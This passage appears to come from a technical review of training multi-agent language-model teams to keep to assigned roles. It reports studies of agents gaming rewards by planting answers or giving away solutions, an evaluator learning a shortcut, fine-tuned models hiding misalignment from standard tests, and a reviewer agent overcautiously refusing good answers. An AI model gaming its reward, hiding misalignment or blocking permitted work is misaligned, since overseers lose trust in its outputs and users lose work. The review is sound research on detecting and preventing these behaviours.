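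*PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge to score each conversation on eight qualities, including accuracy, emotional support and control of leaks. Training compares the scores for each quality within a group of conversations, puts them on a common scale and averages the eight results. Poor control of leaks therefore lowers the average, but better scores on other qualities can offset it.

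Under this rule, training can still reinforce a conversation that contains a leak. For example, if a conversation scores one standard deviation below average on leaks but 0.2 standard deviations above average on each of the other seven qualities, it has a small positive overall advantage of (−1 + 1.4)/8 = +0.05.

PEARL nevertheless raised the leak-control score of a 30-billion-parameter model from 41.1 to 76.5, according to an outside judge. Scores from PEARL's own reward model suggest where the improvement came from:

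| Stage of training | Leak-control score |
|---|---|
| Original model | 63.8 |
| After imitating example conversations | 75.9 |
| After reinforcement learning without separate scaling | 74.1 |
| With each quality scaled separately | 84.7 |
| With rounded scores and a penalty for long conversations | 89.3 |

Without separate scaling, reinforcement learning improved most of the other qualities but slightly weakened leak control. A designer who adds a role penalty to several other rewards should therefore check that the others do not outweigh it. The last three scores may be too high, because the reward model that produced them was also used in training.

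In blind comparisons, teachers preferred PEARL to its original model but preferred GPT-5.1 to PEARL, although GPT-5.1 scored only 51.6 for leak control, so leaking less does not by itself make a better tutor. The Eduardo and PEARL results do not show whether banning leaks works better than penalizing them, because the two studies used different models, students and measures.

### Rewarding an honest refusal

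The reader had a reason to ignore bad passages because a refusal earned no reward. In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, Park, Cho and Lee (2026) gave the agents in a similar team separate rewards. One agent searches for documents, and a second, the generator, answers from them or abstains.

| Documents | Generator's response | Searcher's reward | Generator's reward |
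|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Correct answer | 1 | 1 |
| Sufficient | Wrong answer | 1 | 0 |
| Sufficient | Abstains | 0 | 0 |
| Insufficient | Any answer | 0 | 0 |
| Insufficient | Abstains | 0 | 1 |

These rules don't reward the generator for guessing when the search fails, or lower the searcher's reward when the generator misreads good documents. The generator might learn to abstain too readily, so the researchers also trained it on sufficient documents mixed with irrelevant ones.

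The team averaged 42.3% on seven question-answering benchmarks, compared with 40.3% for the best competing method. The figures were 47.2% and 45.6% with a newer model. Better role rewards therefore don't have to reduce accuracy the way the anchor did.

However, the implementation has a loophole. It counts the documents as sufficient if one of them contains the correct answer or if the generator's answer is correct. So if the generator answers correctly from memory, poor documents count as sufficient and the generator receives the full reward. It would be safer to judge the documents independently of the generator's answer, and swapping the passages would test whether the generator used them.

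### Changing the team's structure

A designer can also make a violation harder. The decomposer found the answers in its passages, so giving the passages only to the solver would remove that source. But the decomposer might then write worse splits, because it would not know which facts were available, and it could still plant answers from memory.

Another option is to limit what one agent passes to another. Park and colleagues gave the generator only the retrieved documents, without the searcher's reasoning. They did this to keep the input simple, but it also prevents the searcher from passing an answer to the generator through its reasoning.

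A stronger partner reduces the incentive to take over its work but requires running a larger model. The partner can also vary during training. Zhou and colleagues paired their question rewriter with three solvers of different sizes. If all eight rewrites of a question failed, the question moved to a stronger solver, and if all eight succeeded, it moved to a weaker one. Removing this system cut a Llama model's score on MATH-500 from 54.0 to 48.2. This is evidence that the system improves accuracy, not that it reduces leaking, and moving to a weaker solver could even increase the rewriter's incentive to leak.

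Training one agent at a time is often recommended because it is more stable. *EviDARL* (2026) alternates between training an agent that gathers evidence from tables and one that reasons over it, freezing each while the other learns. As with Kimi's frozen sub-agents, this keeps the partner from becoming lazy during that stage. But freezing doesn't correct the reward, so the active agent still gets more reward by making its partner's job easier. The 2025 tutor, for example, learned to give away solutions to a student whose weights never changed.

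Training an agent outside the team removes the chance to exploit a partner. Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, compared this with joint training in three workflows on maths and coding problems. They trained one model to answer alone, then placed it in every role. In two of the workflows it matched or beat the jointly trained team, so avoiding joint training may reduce performance little, if at all. A model trained to solve problems may still solve them when its role is to plan, so it needs a role-fidelity probe too.

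Joint training did better in most tests of the third workflow, in which a generator answers and an evaluator can send the answer back. With separate weights for each role, the 1.7-billion-parameter team scored 57.6% on maths, compared with 49.9% for one response from the model trained alone. But the evaluator had learned mainly to send back answers that hit the length limit. At the two larger model sizes, a fixed rule that sent back those answers worked about as well. A designer who wanted the evaluator to find mistakes would get a higher score, but from an evaluator that mainly checks length.

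### Changing the prompts used in training

Recontextualization leaves the reward unchanged. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) describes it as having the model generate answers under prompts that discourage misbehaviour, then training the model on those answers under prompts that permit misbehaviour.

For the planner, the procedure would be:

1. Generate sub-questions with the instruction "Do not include the answer."
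2. Score the team's final answer as usual.
3. Replace the instruction with "You may include the answer" and update the weights as if the planner had received that prompt.

If a planted answer earns a reward, training reinforces planting only where the prompt allows it. If an honest split earns a reward, the planner learns to split honestly even when it has permission to plant. The designer needs only an idea of what the reward might encourage, not a detector. Reversing the swap, by generating under a permissive prompt and training without the permission, strongly encourages misbehaviour.

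The method's developers tested it on single models. In one experiment, the reward favoured lies that a detector missed. When the detector caught 70% of lies, recontextualization led to less deception than ordinary training. When it caught 95%, ordinary training did slightly better, with deception in 4.4% of answers against 6.0% for recontextualization. Recontextualization therefore seems most useful when the designer cannot fix the reward.

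The developers later found that the prompt swap had pushed many answers outside the range from which GRPO learns, which limited how far training could change the model. Random prompts worked about as well in that experiment, so the meaning of the prompts may not explain the result. Recontextualization also weakened instruction-following in some tests, which is a particular concern for a team whose roles exist only as instructions.

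In a related method, inoculation prompting, developers request the unwanted behaviour in training prompts so that the model will not show it under ordinary prompts. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* reports that this gives only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. The method can also hide misalignment from standard tests. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes showed almost no misalignment on standard questions, but could still misbehave when a prompt resembled their training data. Developers who train a planner with swapped prompts should therefore run the role-fidelity probe under both the permissive prompt and the one used in deployment.

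## Deciding whether a role is worth enforcing

Enforcing an agent's role can lower accuracy, take more time or cost more money, and people disagree about when it is worth doing. Some see a role only as a means to a good answer. If training finds a division of labour that scores higher, they conclude that the designer's plan was a poor guess and that enforcing it loses correct answers. Others think the designer chose the role partly for things the score doesn't measure, such as answers that follow the current documents, work that cheap models can do in parallel, a record that people can audit, or a check by someone other than the author. Cao and colleagues take this second view. They argue that when a reader's passage conflicts with its memory, choosing which to trust is a decision about how the system will be used, and that accuracy on the training questions is not enough to decide it.

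### What training finds when it is free to choose

The broadest evidence on what joint training does to roles comes from the three maths and coding workflows that Zeng and colleagues trained. They used Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, with either one set of weights for the whole team or separate weights for each role. Every agent received the same outcome-only reward. All 36 combinations improved on the untrained workflow. These are the maths scores for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, with separate weights in the three teams:

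| System | Before training | After training | What the deciding agent learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, one answer | 25.9% | 49.9% | No deciding agent |
| Generator and evaluator | 28.7% | 57.6% | To send back unfinished answers |
| Three voters and an aggregator | 31.2% | 50.9% | To pick roughly the most common answer |
| Orchestrator, three workers and a synthesizer | 32.1% | 55.5% | Often, to copy the workers' most common answer |

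These results partly support the view that roles are a means to an end. The aggregator was meant to select or combine answers but ended up doing roughly what a vote count does. A designer who cares only about accuracy could replace it with a few lines of code. Joint training may not be necessary either. On maths, the 4-billion-parameter teams with shared weights scored 6 to 12 points lower than the same workflows using copies of a model trained alone.

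But training does not always find the best division of labour, because the result also depends on technical settings. Zeng and colleagues averaged the training loss over each output's own tokens, so a token in a 100-token verdict would count 30 times as much as one in a 3,000-token solution. When the agents shared weights, the deciding agent had a disproportionate influence on the updates, and the agents that solved the problems learned slowly. Separate weights avoided this, but the voters and workers in the larger maths teams became unstable later in training, and accuracy fell. Zeng and colleagues trained each combination only once, on one model family and without tools, so the small differences are unreliable.

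Some teams lose little accuracy without roles. In *Beyond Division of Labor*, Yang and colleagues gave their planner, executor and reviewer the same prompt, which assigned no roles. On competition maths, the share of runs in which all three agents acted as solvers in the first round rose from at most 12% to at least 85%. The team's first submitted answers were about as accurate as before for two models and 5 points more accurate for the third.

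Yang and colleagues call part of a team "load-bearing" if removing it reliably lowers performance when the number of calls and the available information stay the same. By this standard, the division of labour was not load-bearing for the first answer. However, one model played all three agents, so no agent had an ability the others lacked. The standard also covers only task performance, so a role that exists to leave an audit trail would fail it even if the trail were essential.

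Letting agents choose their own roles has produced mixed results. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) compared ways of coordinating 4 to 256 agents. Teams whose agents worked in a fixed order but picked their own roles did 14% better than centrally coordinated teams and 44% better than teams with complete freedom. With weaker models, a rigid structure worked better. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) reports that teams consistently fail to use their experts, and concludes that current teams will probably need explicit roles. Some structure therefore seems to help accuracy, though the designer may not need to specify every role.

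### Does the work need a team?

If accuracy is the only goal, a single agent may be enough. Teams usually make more model calls, so a fair comparison gives the single agent similar resources. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) re-examined nine published studies with this in mind. In 53 of the 123 comparisons where a team beat one answer from a single agent, the lead disappeared when the single agent could combine several answers, for example by voting. Across all comparisons with sampled or resource-matched single agents, teams scored 4.2 points lower on average.

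In one of the nine studies, by Choi and colleagues, the conclusion depends on the baseline. A single answer was correct 67.0% of the time, a vote among five agents before they debated was correct 74.7% of the time, and their debate was correct 71.5% of the time. The debate was 4.5 points more accurate than a single answer, but the discussion lowered accuracy by about 3 points from the initial vote. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so the averages do not show how often teams help in general.

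*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026), one of the nine, tested five team designs against a single agent on multi-step questions, including some from MuSiQue, the source of the decomposer's questions. Each system had the same budget of thinking tokens, which cover intermediate reasoning but not prompts or final answers. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0%, and a planner with workers in sequence averaged 37.6%. The teams had a clear average lead only at 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning.

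Tran and Kiela explain the result with an inequality from information theory. If an agent writes a message M from the context C, and Y is the correct answer, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A planner's message can lose information from its documents but cannot add any. This guarantees an advantage only for an ideal reader. A real model may miss facts in a long or noisy context, and a team that filters the context could then do better.

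Whether a role is worth enforcing also depends on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared 260 configurations with matched compute. Decentralised teams did 9.2% better than a single agent on web navigation, but every team design did 39% to 70% worse on planning tasks in which each step constrains the next.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists three conditions under which communication can raise accuracy: the agents hold different information, an outside check can distinguish good changes from bad ones, or different models make different mistakes. A planner and solver that share weights and documents meet none of these conditions unless the designer adds an outside check.

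Splitting information among agents so that they need to work together can make them less accurate. In one of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiments, five copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model each saw only some of the clues to a four-choice question. After a debate, they were right 18.2% of the time, worse than guessing, while one copy with all the clues was right 92.5% of the time. Every agent mentioned all its private clues in only 6% of cases. A designer who hides documents from a planner to stop it from planting answers should check for a similar drop in accuracy.

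### Requirements that the score leaves out

These comparisons mostly measure accuracy and compute. A less accurate team can still be the right choice if someone needs what the roles provide. But if nobody reads the planner's sub-questions and using a cheaper solver saves no money, a planner that answers the question itself has made the solver unnecessary. The designer should then remove the solver instead of penalising the planner. Keeping both wastes money and produces a log in which they appear to divide the work when they no longer do.

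Independent checking is the requirement with the most direct evidence. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models as solvers and verifiers. It defines a verifier's gain as the share of accepted answers that are correct, minus the solver's own accuracy. Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time and a verifier accepts 90% of its correct answers. If the verifier also accepts 30% of the wrong ones, about 82% of accepted answers are correct, a gain of 22 points. If it accepts 60% of the wrong ones, the gain falls to 9 points.

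Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from having a model from a different family check them. Stronger models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it came from their own family. Using the same model as writer and reviewer may therefore weaken the review, even when both agents keep to their roles.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, found a similar pattern in a small study of 30 programs, tutorials and scripts with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors, and replacing one with a review by a different model raised this to 56.7%. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the improvement may reflect that model's ability more than its independence. The comparison is also less certain because Song had no raw outputs for the same-model reviews.

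### Keeping to a role too strictly

An agent can also follow its role so closely that the team fails at its task. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a form of goal drift, in which a temporary subgoal or an agent's role objective displaces the overall goal. In the paper's example, searchers deliver good answers, but a verifier keeps rejecting them because it accepts only answers that are beyond doubt, and the extra rounds of revision can make the team fail at a task it would otherwise have completed.

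Shen and colleagues' remedy is a separate steering agent that sees the overall goal and the messages between agents, and can add a note to a message or send it back. In a team with five roles, a steering agent trained with reinforcement learning raised the average score on seven question-answering benchmarks from 42.5 to 47.8. An untrained one lowered it to 35.3 and increased the number of agent turns from 9 to 24, so a poor steering agent can make the delays worse. Shen and colleagues do not report how often the verifier rejected good answers before and after steering, so the improvement may have come from correcting other mistakes.

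*Beyond Division of Labor* provides a more direct test. Teams needed the reviewer's approval to submit an answer to an evaluator, which had the solution and returned a hint after each failure. With a Gemma model, the team with roles corrected 22% of its wrong first answers, compared with 61% for the team without roles. Even in later rounds, when its prompt allowed approval, the reviewer refused 75% of the time. The third agent in the team without roles refused 4% of the time.

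Yang and colleagues then kept every role prompt but submitted the answer in every round, whatever the reviewer decided. On 400 problems, the share of wrong first answers that the team corrected rose from 20% to 61%. The reviewer's power to block submissions was therefore a large part of the problem, at least for this model. The result depends on a free and reliable evaluator. If each submission costs money or can do harm, as in a software release, a cautious reviewer may be worth the delay.

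Enforcing roles through message format has its own drawbacks. Yang and colleagues also tried a form with no field for the planner's answer. The planner stopped stating answers, but in 7% to 19% of first rounds a judge still found no real division of labour, because an agent can do the work without labelling the result as an answer. Between 8% and 17% of runs never finished, mostly because agents could not produce a valid form. With those runs counted as wrong, accuracy fell by 2 points for one model and did not change significantly for the other two. Excluding them would have made enforcement look helpful for all three.

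Role descriptions can also outweigh stated incentives. Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026), in *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, had four agents play an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen in 53 environmental scenarios. In 12 of these, the payoffs favoured a polluting outcome. Agents given descriptions of their roles' motives almost never reached that outcome, even when they could see the full payoff table. Without the descriptions, two Qwen models reached it 65% to 90% of the time.

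The descriptions may have encouraged a general preference for environmentally friendly choices rather than loyalty to a role, since an industrialist has an obvious reason to pollute when polluting pays. In the 41 scenarios whose payoffs favoured the green outcome, removing the descriptions and showing the payoffs reduced the larger Qwen model's rate of reaching a stable outcome from 96.1% to 16.6%, so without the descriptions the model was not simply following the payoffs. None of these agents trained on the payoffs, whereas the decomposer trained on its reward and learned to ignore part of its role prompt.

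### A test for each role

Before enforcing a role, a designer should name the property it protects, when that property matters, and what would be lost without it. If the designer cannot name all three, the role is probably only a means to an end, and training can be free to change it. The designer should decide this separately for each role. In *Mind Your Own Role*, Yang and colleagues found that a few roles did most of the overstepping, so enforcing every role equally would waste effort.

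| Role | Property | When it matters | Loss if it fails | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | Answers follow the current documents | The documents change or contradict the model's memory | Outdated answers that look normal | Enforce if the documents change often or mistakes are costly |
| Planner | Cheaper solvers do the work, and the steps are open to inspection | The solver saves money, or someone checks the steps | Higher costs and a misleading record | Enforce only if someone uses the property |
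| Tutor | The student does the reasoning | The student must later work alone | The student learns less | Enforce, but allow hints |
| Code reviewer | Someone other than the author checks the code | The tests miss errors | Faulty code that seems to have passed review | Enforce the separation, but limit the power to block |

For the reader, a designer can estimate how often the documents must change for enforcement to pay. Role Anchor cost Cao and colleagues' retrieval team about 7 points of ordinary accuracy and gained 28 points on swapped passages. If a share c of questions concerns changed documents, the gain exceeds the cost when

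0.28c > 0.067(1 − c),

or when c is above about 19%. If an outdated answer does five times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the threshold falls to about 5%. These figures only illustrate the method, because the swapped passages were always relevant and the ordinary search results were not.

The case for enforcing the planner's role is weaker. Holding the decomposer to its role led to about 25 fewer correct answers per hundred, and few designers would accept that loss for a record that nobody reads. The record might justify the loss in a medical or legal team whose staff check each step, but a stronger solver would be a better first remedy.

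The system exists to tutor, so a higher score from giving away solutions has no value to the designer. But the role can be enforced too strictly, because a student who gets too little help will struggle. Macina and colleagues also found that training on single problems made their tutor stop withdrawing support gradually and assigning independent work. Those practices help only on later problems, which the reward did not cover. A designer who wants them would need to test students over several lessons.

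A code reviewer should not rewrite the program, because then nobody would have independently checked the new version. A different model from the one that wrote the code is a sensible choice for reviewer if it is strong enough to find errors. The reviewer's power should depend on what happens after approval. If reliable tests follow and a failed attempt does little harm, the team could submit the code with the reviewer's objections attached after one or two rejections. If approval releases the code to users, the reviewer should be able to block the release until a person has looked at the dispute.
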